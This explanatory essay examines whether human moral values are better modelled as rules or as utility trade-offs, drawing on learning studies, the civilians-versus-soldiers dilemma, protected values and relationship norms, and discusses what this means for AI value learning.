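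According to the size principle, when several rules fit the examples, the examples favour the rule that covers the fewest cases. May (2023) illustrates this with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend picks one of several dice with between 6 and 10 sides and rolls it 12 times, always getting less than 6. The ten-sided die could have produced these rolls, but each one is 10/6 times as likely with the six-sided die, so together they favour the six-sided die by about 459 to 1.

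The principle depends on how the learner gets the examples. Suppose Mia had found three cases by chance and asked an adult about each. The adult would call all three wrong under either rule, so the answers would give her no reason to prefer one. She learns more when adults choose their examples from everything the rule forbids, because the absence of a certain kind of example is then evidence.

Rare exceptions take much longer to learn this way. Suppose the adults' rule allows people to break promises in emergencies, and one broken promise in 50 involves an emergency. Each example of a wrongly broken promise then favours the rule with the exception by only 50 to 49, so Mia would need 35 such examples before the evidence favoured it by 2 to 1. She would learn it at once if an adult told her that somebody was right to break a promise and go to the hospital. May notes that parents tell children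 not to lie but rarely say what the exceptions are. He thinks children learn these partly from experience, for instance by noticing that nobody punishes white lies and that being told one doesn't hurt much.

### Acts or outcomes

The size principle could explain how people come to hold side constraints. A person's own broken promises are a small part of all broken promises, so someone who hears only about the first kind should infer a rule about her own acts rather than a goal of minimising broken promises. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) offers an explanation of this kind as an alternative to the views that such distinctions come from emotion or an innate moral grammar.

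In some of the experiments that the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes, participants saw examples of someone breaking an unfamiliar rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome, and then judged new cases. They extended the rule to similar acts, but they applied it to failures to prevent an outcome only if the original examples had included such failures.

In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants inferred a rule about acts from a single example. The size principle alone doesn't easily explain this, because if the broad rule covers twice as many cases as the narrow one, a single example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Participants probably expected a rule about acts before they saw any examples. Ayars and Nichols suggest that participants had learned to expect this because most of the rules people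 learn are about acts. A belief about what sort of rule to expect is called an overhypothesis.

They tested the idea in three studies:

- In the first, participants learned either three rules against causing an outcome or three rules against allowing one. They then learned a new rule. Those who had learned the rules against allowing were more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing.
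- In the second, participants learned either one rule against allowing an outcome or three. Those who had learned three were more likely to interpret a new rule the same way.
- In the third, participants read about laws that punish only deliberate acts or laws that also punish accidents. Those who had read about the second kind were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

These results show that experience with other rules can change what people expect of a new one, but not whether the expectation originally came from experience. Participants had been learning rules all their lives, and they could also have had an innate bias.

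The experimenters also chose the candidate rules, by building the examples and test cases around the difference between causing and allowing. A learner can use the size principle to rank the rules she has in mind, but not to come up with them, and it always favours the smallest rule that fits. If Mia's three examples were all different, she could suppose that the adults forbid only those three things. The size principle favours this rule over the one with four kinds of case by (4/3)³, or about 2.4 to 1, yet the rule gives her no guidance about the fourth. To generalise, she must already think some rules are more natural than others. Learners can get some of this preference from overhypotheses, but in these studies they formed the overhypotheses from rules that the experimenters supplied.

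The studies also did not compare a rule with a utility function. A participant who thought that causing the outcome was very bad and allowing it was only slightly bad could have given the same answers as one who had inferred a rule against causing it.

*Learning social rules* raises a different objection: people can ask what a rule is for. Extending a rule no further than the examples makes sense if the rule is arbitrary, but moral rules usually have a purpose. If Mia works out that promises let people rely on each other, she can infer that she should warn a friend whose secret is about to come out, even though none of her examples involved a warning. The post adds that thinking about a rule's purpose can improve the rule as well as extend it. For example, a law that lets only men vote has no purpose that would justify excluding women.

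Friendship may need wider rules than the size principle suggests. May points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. Someone who had learned only which acts to avoid would be a disappointing friend. The learner must also decide whom a rule covers. Many researchers attribute children's assumptions about this to a bias towards their own group. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2021) reply in *Is children's norm learning rational?* that these researchers used an unsuitable standard for bias, and they interpret the findings differently.

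### Six weights for each person

Utilities can also be easy to learn if a few general concerns generate many of the weights. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model a person's utility as a weighted sum of her own welfare and other people's:

utility = s × (her own welfare) + (1 − s) × Σ aⱼ × (welfare of person j)

Here s is the weight she puts on herself, and aⱼ is the weight she puts on person j. She doesn't need to decide aⱼ separately for everyone she meets. It is the sum of the weights of all the principles that apply to her relationship with that person. Suppose Ana has these weights:

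| Principle | Weight | Applies to Ben? | Applies to a stranger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herself | 0.40 | No | No |
| Family | 0.20 | No | No |
| People with whom she exchanges help, such as friends | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| Members of her group | 0.10 | Yes | No |
| Members of a wider cooperative community | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| Everyone | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |

Ben's weight is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.40, and a stranger's is 0.05. Ana's utility therefore rises by 0.40 for each unit of welfare she gains, 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 for each unit Ben gains, and 0.03 for each unit a stranger gains. She would give up 3 units of her own welfare if Ben gained more than 5, but a stranger would have to gain more than 40. If she makes a new friend in the same group and community, we can predict, without having seen them together, that she will treat the friend as she treats Ben. The model also allows an extra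 weight for a personal attachment, which Dev would presumably have.

In a group of 20 people, giving each person a separate weight for each of the 19 others takes 20 × 19 = 380 weights. With six principles, each person needs six weights, or 120 in all. A newcomer would add 40 separate weights but only six weights on principles. However, the learner must also know how people are related. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that the learner can see who is family and who belongs to which group, but must infer who exchanges help. Any of the 190 pairs might exchange help, although whether a pair does is a yes-or-no fact, and they assume that few pairs do.

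The learner infers people's weights from their choices, assuming that they usually, but not always, choose what gives them more utility. It also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, so one member's choices provide evidence about the others' weights.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in simulations of a society of 20 people divided into two groups. In each choice, someone decided either whether to accept a loss to give another person a larger benefit, or which of two people would receive a benefit. The amounts were new every time, and most of the choices the learner saw came from its own family and group. The researchers report the learner's estimates after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 choices. It soon learned the weights of its family and group, but its estimates for the other group remained very uncertain. It was also slower to learn which pairs exchanged help,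 and made more mistakes about them.

The choices in these simulations came from the model itself, so the results show that the method can recover weights when people choose as the model assumes, but not that children learn this way. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) later drew on the same approach to learn from human moral judgements, for use in autonomous vehicles.

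The model also predicts how values change. It assumes that people adopt the values of those they care about and adjust their principles to fit their feelings for particular people. For example, a father who regards gay people as outsiders may learn that his own child is gay. If he still loves the child, he can make his principles consistent with that love by putting less weight on his group and more on everyone.

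In simulations that began with people who cared mainly about their family and group, how quickly values changed depended on how many people formed a new attachment in each generation. When attachments were to people chosen at random, values hardly changed if 5 per cent formed one, but concern for people in general dominated after three generations if 25 per cent did. When people mostly formed attachments to those they already met often, this took about ten generations even at 25 per cent. Once established, concern for everyone survived new attachments within the group, but hatred of a particular person could narrow someone's concern. Researchers could test these predictions by studying real attachments over time.

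Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave rules of the form "do not do X" to future work. Their model also cannot represent interactions between principles, because it adds their weights together. They give the example of parents, who may usually favour their own child but not while chaperoning a school trip. The role changes how much the family relationship counts, so a learner would need either a separate set of weights for chaperones or a rule about when to use the usual ones.

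### A rule or a large weight?

Suppose Ben has seen Ana keep her word on 20 Saturdays, and what she gave up was never worth more than 50 utility to her. This fits an absolute rule against breaking promises, but it also fits a utility function in which breaking a promise loses her 51, 70 or a million. If Ben then sees her give up something worth 200 to keep a promise, he can rule out 51 and 70 but not a million. However many Saturdays he watches her keep her word, some large enough loss will fit her choices as well as the rule does.

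A broken promise is also consistent with both explanations. If she breaks her promise to Ben because Dev is in hospital, her rule may have an exception for emergencies, or staying with Dev may have outweighed the promise.

Ben could look for cases in which several smaller reasons add up. Suppose Ana keeps her promise when she only has a cold or when Dev is only upset, but breaks it when she has a cold and Dev is upset. We would expect this if each reason to break the promise had a weight of 40 and keeping it had a weight of 70. A list of rules can match this with an exception for having a cold while Dev is upset. If Ben sees many such combinations, weights will be a much simpler explanation, but if small reasons never add up, a rule will be simpler. Since each form can imitate the other, his choice depends partly on which explanations he finds natural, as well as on what Ana has done.

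### Separating wants from mistakes

So far we have assumed that Ana's choices roughly reflect what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a learner can infer without that assumption. They split a person into a reward function, which assigns numbers to what she might do in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her habits, biases and lapses. They also make the learner's task as easy as possible by giving it what she would do in every situation.

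Even then, any reward function fits Ana's behavior, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces exactly what she does. The learner can't avoid the risk of a large loss by acting cautiously, either. Whatever it does on her behalf, she might have a reward function for which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

As we saw when Ana slept through her alarm, looking for the simplest explanation doesn't exclude strange pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann give three:

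| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed list of what to do in each situation |
| To do exactly what she does | She takes the option with the highest reward |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | She takes the option with the lowest reward |

In any reasonable programming language, none of these pairs is much more complex than the simplest pair that fits Ana's behaviour. Running the simplest pair's planner on its reward function reproduces her behaviour, and a short wrapper, like the ones that convert between rules and utilities, turns that behaviour into any pair in the table.

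In the pair we would consider correct, Ana might want to keep her promises but sometimes oversleep. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a full account would be more complex than the pairs in the table, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and may change their minds when someone asks the question differently. Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of the argument a conjecture, since they have no formal definition of a reasonable pair. Their warning about simplicity doesn't depend entirely on this conjecture, because reversing both Ana's wants and her way of choosing gives a pair about as complex as the correct one.

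The same problem arises if we describe her aims as rules. A planner could produce the same behaviour by following her rules with occasional lapses or by doing the opposite of what a reversed list requires.

People nevertheless infer each other's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must already share the necessary assumptions. Many learning methods, including that of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones. If Ana keeps 45 of 50 promises, this assumption rules out the reversed pair and suggests that she wants to keep them.

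But it treats her mistakes as random. If she sleeps through her alarm whenever she has promised to arrive before eight, the learner will conclude that she doesn't care about early promises. A more flexible method, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, starts by assuming random mistakes and then adjusts the planner to fit her systematic errors. It still needs that initial assumption, because a planner that could adjust without limit would again fit any reward function.

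### Combining partial preferences

Armstrong has since proposed looking for preferences in how people think about situations, as well as in what they do. He told the Future of Life Institute that the project would first identify people's internal models of the world and the "partial preferences" in them, then combine these preferences into an overall preference for each person. An AI would do most of this, but people would have to build in the assumptions it needs.

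A partial preference compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. To find Ana's partial preferences, we could ask her short, non-leading questions and estimate how strongly she holds each preference. The proposed method then groups similar preferences, extends each group to new situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Preferences about preferences can change how much each one counts. If Ana wants to be more generous, for instance, her generous preferences get more weight.

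The result is a utility function over whole histories, so it can assign value to keeping a promise. It would represent an absolute rule as a large weight unless the method treated absolute rules specially.

Armstrong wants a utility function because he expects it to be stable. He thinks people who gain more control over their own minds will move towards one anyway, since inconsistent preferences lead them to lose value for no benefit. He would rather have a messy function that keeps what a person cares about than revise the preferences until they agree with each other, which philosophers call reaching reflective equilibrium. Very simple preferences agree easily, so this process could discard much of what matters to the person.

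The proposal requires assuming that these internal comparisons are Ana's preferences. This is a choice about what to count as a preference, and her behaviour can't confirm it. The proposal also requires assuming that we can tell which thoughts are about Ben or about money, measure the strength of different preferences on one scale, and ask questions without creating the preferences we are looking for.

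Adding up comparisons that each change one thing can also miss interactions, such as the one between Ana's job and her move to Dev's city. The method would need separate comparisons for moving with a job and moving without one.

Armstrong thinks the hardest problem is that people have no preferences about many situations. His example is a newly elected leader who starts to act like an authoritarian. People may have firm views about resisting tyranny and about accepting election results, but this case partly fits both, and they may never have considered it. Similarly, if Ben dies the week before his move, Ana may not know whether her promise now commits her to helping his family clear the flat. Her rule about promises doesn't mention this case, and a utility function built from her past answers would assign it a number she didn't choose.

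## Do people's moral judgements follow rules or trade-offs?

We chose whether Ana followed rules or weighed things up in each example, so we need experiments to find out how real people judge. If someone is making a trade-off, their judgement should change once enough is at stake on the other side, whereas a strict rule should give the same judgement however much is at stake.

### Civilians and soldiers

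Experiments on moral dilemmas usually offer only two options, such as pushing or not pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) gave 1,745 US adults a dilemma with options in between. Country A is certain to win a war against country B, but can choose how. Fighting on with conventional weapons kills soldiers on both sides, while bombing B's cities kills civilians but makes B surrender sooner. A can also combine the two. Participants chose the combination that felt morally right to them in 21 scenarios. Between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian killed saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers.

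Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene had speculated that people experience the ban on harming bystanders as an absolute demand that they can't weigh against anything else. If so, participants should either spare all the civilians or save all the soldiers, and choose a compromise only by mistake. But 71 per cent chose a compromise at least once, and most of those people chose several.

Guzmán and colleagues then checked whether each person's answers fitted together, using a condition that economists apply to shoppers. A shopper who faces different prices on different days should not show by her purchases that she prefers one basket to a second, and also the second to the first. Economists call this condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. In the war dilemma, the price of saving soldiers is the number of civilians killed. Suppose a participant makes these two choices, with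 deaths in millions:

| Scenario | Options | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 civilians and 6 soldiers; 1 and 4; 2 and 2; 3 and 0 | 3 civilians and 0 soldiers |
| Second | 0 civilians and 7 soldiers; 1 and 4; 2 and 0 | 1 civilian and 4 soldiers |

Her first choice shows that she finds killing 3 million civilians at least as right as killing 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers. Her second shows that she finds killing 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers at least as right as killing 2 million civilians. By transitivity, she must find killing 3 million civilians at least as right as killing 2 million, although no soldiers die in either case. This violates the condition if we assume that fewer deaths are better. (Guzmán and colleagues count the people saved rather than killed, which gives the same verdict here.)

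A violation can also involve a chain of several choices, so 21 answers can contain up to 152 violations. The table gives the results for the main version of the dilemma, in which neither the civilians nor the soldiers wanted the war. The last three rows show results from computer simulations for comparison.

| Who answers | Share with no violations | Median number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
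| Participants who chose at least one compromise | 59% | 0 |
| Simulated people who choose at random | 1% or less | 61 |
| Simulated people who react to the number of soldiers saved as participants did on average | about 0% | 45 |
| Consistent participants with one random slip added | 39% | 1 |

Guzmán and colleagues assume that saving more people is always better, and that each additional soldier saved is worth at most as many civilian lives as the one before. Without such assumptions, any set of answers would fit a utility function, because the person could be indifferent between all the options.

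### What do consistent answers prove?

Guzmán and colleagues explain the results with a "rightness function", which they think the mind builds for each dilemma. It assigns every imaginable solution a level of rightness, depending on how much weight the person puts on civilians and on soldiers. A separate process picks the available solution with the highest level, which the person simply feels is right. A rightness function is a utility function for moral judgements. Guzmán and colleagues believe that it really exists in memory for a while, whereas many economists say only that people choose as if they had a utility function.

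If a participant's answers contain no violations, some ranking of the solutions fits all of them, so a utility function fits too, but this doesn't show that her mind computes one. In the main version, 17 per cent of participants saved all the soldiers every time and 14 per cent spared all the civilians every time. Neither pattern can violate the condition, and these two groups make up more than two-fifths of the participants who passed. The rule "spare as many civilians as you can, then save as many soldiers as you can" would produce the second group's answers without any weighing.

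Consistent compromises are better evidence of weighing, but a rule can produce them too. Suppose someone follows the rule "never kill more than half of the civilians at risk, and within that limit save as many soldiers as possible". She would choose a compromise in all 15 scenarios that offer one and would never violate the consistency condition. Guzmán and colleagues argue that no inflexible rule could produce such choices, and that conscious reasoning couldn't either, because the person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. But someone following this rule wouldn't need to remember any of her earlier answers. Her rule has the same form as Barrington's Filtered Maximization, which first excludes some options and then picks the best of the rest.

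Most participants were probably not following this rule. It never saves more than half of the soldiers, whereas participants on average saved a larger share when each civilian death saved more soldiers. The function that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to the average answers implies saving about 56 per cent of the soldiers if each civilian death saves two, and about 80 per cent if it saves seven. A rule whose limit varied with the number of soldiers saved per civilian death might fit the answers better. In *The World According to GARP* (Estrada, 2022), Guzmán calls a rightness function the "best explanation" of consistent judgements. That is reasonable as a comparison with the five alternatives the study considered, but they did not include the rule about half of the civilians.

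The fitted function is close to a sum. If c is the number of civilians who survive and s the number of soldiers, it is approximately

√(0.61c) + √(0.39s)

The weights add up to 1, and civilians count for more than soldiers. Participants also judged a second version, in which either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. The civilians' weight fell to 0.49 if they had supported the war and rose to 0.80 if the soldiers had volunteered. So a weighted sum works within each version, but a utility function that covers the original and both variants needs an interaction between how many people die and whether they chose the war.

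Guzmán and colleagues take the change in weights as evidence that the mind builds a new function for each situation. But participants' answers fit equally well with a single function in which consent affects how much a death counts. The answers also provide no evidence about judgements of gambles, since participants knew how many people would die under each option.

### Values that are not for sale

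Outside such experiments, people often say that they would never make certain trade-offs. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) gives the example of people who think no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old-growth forest. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called such commitments "protected values" in 1997. According to the summary of their work in *Big Data in Insurance*, some people with protected values would give way only above an extremely high threshold, while others refuse any compromise. In a utility function, the first attitude can be represented by a large finite weight, while the second requires lexical priority.

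The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied when people regard a trade-off as taboo. According to *What's Bad Is Easy*, they typically do so when someone asks them to express something they value, such as freedom, in an unfamiliar unit, such as dollars. They may then object to the unit more than to giving something up. Ana might be offended if a stranger offered her $500 to let Ben down, but she would let him down without hesitation to be with Dev in hospital. The war dilemma weighs lives against lives, not money, so its participants could make trade-offs there and still have protected values.

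Baron and Leshner asked people to think of counterexamples to their own protected values, and this had some effect on whether they still held them. Someone who says an old forest should never be cleared, for example, may not have considered clearing part of it to stop a fire from reaching a town. People resolved conflicts between two protected values in much the same way as conflicts between other values. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* concludes that some protected values are moral rules that people overstate because they haven't thought of the exceptions.

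Refusals to take money can be more stable. In *The price of your soul*, 43 participants chose between pairs of statements about their personal values. They could then name a price in an auction for changing each answer, or refuse to sell it. On average they offered to sell 58.6 per cent of their answers, but individuals ranged from 8.1 to 100 per cent. Most either asked for $1 or refused to sell. Six to 14 months later, 96.4 per cent of the answers they had refused to sell were unchanged. Participants said they had based 73.2 per cent of the answers they refused to sell on right and wrong, compared with 27.8 per cent of those they had offered to sell.

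The gap between $1 and a refusal is what we would expect if people will trade some of their values for money but not others. But researchers can test a refusal in an auction only up to the sums they can afford to pay. They can ask about any sum in a questionnaire, but respondents lose nothing by agreeing with a strong statement. For example, *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?* measured protected values partly by asking whether integrity is a value "that one should not sacrifice, no matter the benefits".

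Together, the studies suggest that people are more willing to break a moral rule for a good reason than for money. We could represent this with a rule that lists the acceptable reasons, or with a utility function that penalises breaking a promise for money more than breaking it to help someone in need. Neither a rule without exceptions nor a single price for breaking the rule describes the pattern well.

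### Cutting in line

If protected values are often rules with unstated exceptions, how do people recognise an exception? Awad and colleagues studied this with the rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people online and analysed the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about people with different reasons for wanting to cut in line at a deli (12 reasons), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). The reasons included needing a new spoon, needing sugar urgently because of diabetes, and having a flight in 20 minutes.

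Participants said whether each person could cut in line. They also rated, from −50 to 50, how much better or worse off this would make the person cutting, various people in the line, and everyone if all people in that situation did the same.

Participants' judgements didn't fit the rule "never cut in line", or a version that let people cut if they didn't want the main service. Many cases fell between general approval and general disapproval, which Awad and colleagues take as a first hint that participants were not using a simple rule. However, each participant could answer only yes or no. If half of them had a rule that let the person with the spoon go first and half had a rule that didn't, the approval rate would be 50 per cent without anyone weighing trade-offs.

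The ratings provide better evidence. Approval of cutting in line was most closely related to what participants thought would happen if everyone in that situation did it. It was also related to the effects on people waiting, but the benefit to the person cutting had no clear effect. That is surprising if participants were adding up everyone's welfare, since the person cutting usually has the most to gain. It fits better with the idea that people ask which exceptions everybody could accept.

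Half of the participants rated the effects before judging whether cutting was acceptable, and half afterwards. The order made no significant difference in any of the 25 cases. Awad and colleagues suspect that participants had already thought about the effects when they judged. Participants may instead have judged by a rule, with the ratings playing no part.

Awad and colleagues extended CP-nets, the networks of conditional preferences described earlier, to represent the results. Their version has one layer for facts about the situation, one for a person's evaluations of it, and one for her judgement. An arrow straight from the facts to the judgement represents quick rule-following, while a path through the evaluations represents slower thought. For instance, the airport has its own arrow to the judgement because participants judged cutting in line there differently from doing so at the deli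 or the bathroom.

They drew the arrows by testing which variables were related. To check whether the reason for cutting affects the evaluations, they compared 300 pairs of cases on seven ratings, which required 2,100 tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 105 of these would be significant by chance. The main text also doesn't report how accurately the network predicts new judgements, or whether a simpler model would do as well. The network therefore shows which considerations may matter, but we have little reason to prefer it to a weighted sum or a list of exceptions.

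### The same act between different people

The people in these lines are mostly strangers, whereas Ana's hardest choices concern a friend and a partner. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, asked 423 people in the United States what they expect of different relationships, such as those between siblings, housemates or romantic partners. They distinguished four functions that a relationship can serve, which *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* describes as follows:

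- Care: meeting someone's basic needs without expecting anything in return.
- Reciprocity: exchanging favours or goods, tit for tat.
- Hierarchy: one person having authority over the other.
- Mating: sex, or finding and keeping a partner.

In a second study, with 1,320 participants, these expectations predicted how wrong people would find an act in a particular relationship. They were better predictors than how closely related the two people were, how close they were or how much they depended on each other.

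The theory implies that the relationship and the act interact, because an act is worse if it undermines something that the relationship is supposed to provide. Ana's friendship with Ben involves care but no authority, and the reverse is largely true of her relationship with her manager. The wrongness of two acts might then look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Not visiting them in hospital | Ignoring their instructions |
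|---|---|---|
| Ben | 8 | 1 |
| Her manager | 2 | 7 |

The interaction is 8 − 1 − 2 + 7 = 12. As with Ana's job and her move, no sum can even rank these four cases correctly.

*Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* describes similar earlier findings. People may judge it gravely wrong not to help a family member but acceptable not to help a customer. They tolerate cruel remarks about someone's weight from a parent but not from a colleague. If people also expect less help from colleagues than from parents, then which relationship makes an act worse depends on the act, so adding separate values for the act and the relationship fails to represent these judgements too.

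The interaction can still be represented compactly. We could give each relationship four numbers for how strongly it should serve each function, and each act four numbers for how far it undermines them. Multiplying the two numbers for each function and adding the four products gives the wrongness. For 20 relationships and 100 acts, this takes 480 numbers, while a separate number for every combination takes 2,000. However, these products may leave something out, because acts that weakened several functions attracted harsher judgements. *Author Correction* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2024) clarifies this result, which the original article had described the wrong way round. Better predictions than those from closeness or kinship also don't show how much accuracy a plain sum would lose.

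### Is utility the wrong model of values?

Even a utility function that predicted all these judgements might be a poor description of what people value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the common assumption that preferences are the basic facts about human values and that a utility function can represent them.

One objection Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise to utility functions is that some values have no common scale. Suppose someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If she can't rank the two options, her preferences have a gap that a utility function can't represent. They cite experiments in which people had such gaps, and conclude that utility functions can only approximate what people prefer.

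The war study doesn't refute this, because its participants had to choose in every scenario. But if most of them had found the options impossible to compare and had chosen arbitrarily, their answers would have contained many violations. Either they could compare the options or they had a rule that made comparison unnecessary.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a preference shows only that someone ranks one option above another, not why. They think people construct their preferences in stages. A person first evaluates the options using concepts such as honesty or helpfulness, then combines these evaluations into a ranking as far as she can, and finally decides. A utility function records the ranking but not the reasons, so it may not be enough to predict what she would want in a new situation.

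One reply is to add the concepts to the utility function, with separate weights for honesty and helpfulness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this isn't enough, because we can't observe helpfulness the way we observe pay. We have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act helped. This is a difficulty, but it also applies to the rule "be helpful". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that utility functions are useful because they are compact. A complete list of someone's comparisons would be far too long and would give her little guidance in new situations.

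*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) makes four related criticisms, the first of which concerns inner conflict. A drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. In one experiment, children could point at a tray with two treats or a tray with five, knowing that they would get the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five and got two. If we inferred their preferences from this choice, we would conclude that they preferred fewer treats.

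We can call the children's pointing a mistake if we have other evidence of what they wanted, as we could when Ana slept through her alarm. We can also treat being free of the craving as an aspect of the addict's life and give it a weight.

Sotala's second criticism is that utility functions ignore the difference between wanting something and liking it, which involve distinct processes in the brain. A person can crave something she doesn't enjoy. An outcome can include both the craving and the enjoyment, but somebody has to decide how much each should count, and the person's choices alone don't determine that.

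His third point, which he quotes from van Gelder, is that utility theory doesn't explain how values change, and neither does a fixed list of rules. Guzmán and colleagues' participants changed their weights when they learned who had chosen the war, and we could describe that change within one function because we knew its cause. If Ana cares less about her promises in ten years and we don't know why, we will need a new function or a new list of rules.

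The last criticism is that a utility function doesn't show how to extend someone's values to new cases. American law traditionally held that landowners owned everything above their land, up to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have let them sue over every flight over their land. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because landowners lost little and it made air travel possible. Someone who knew only that people preferred ownership to extend upwards indefinitely couldn't have worked this out.

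But "landowners own everything above their land" is a rule, and when aeroplanes arrived it gave no better guidance than the bare preference. A utility function that gave weight to both using one's land undisturbed and being able to travel could have given the answer, if anyone had thought to describe the outcomes in those terms before aeroplanes existed.
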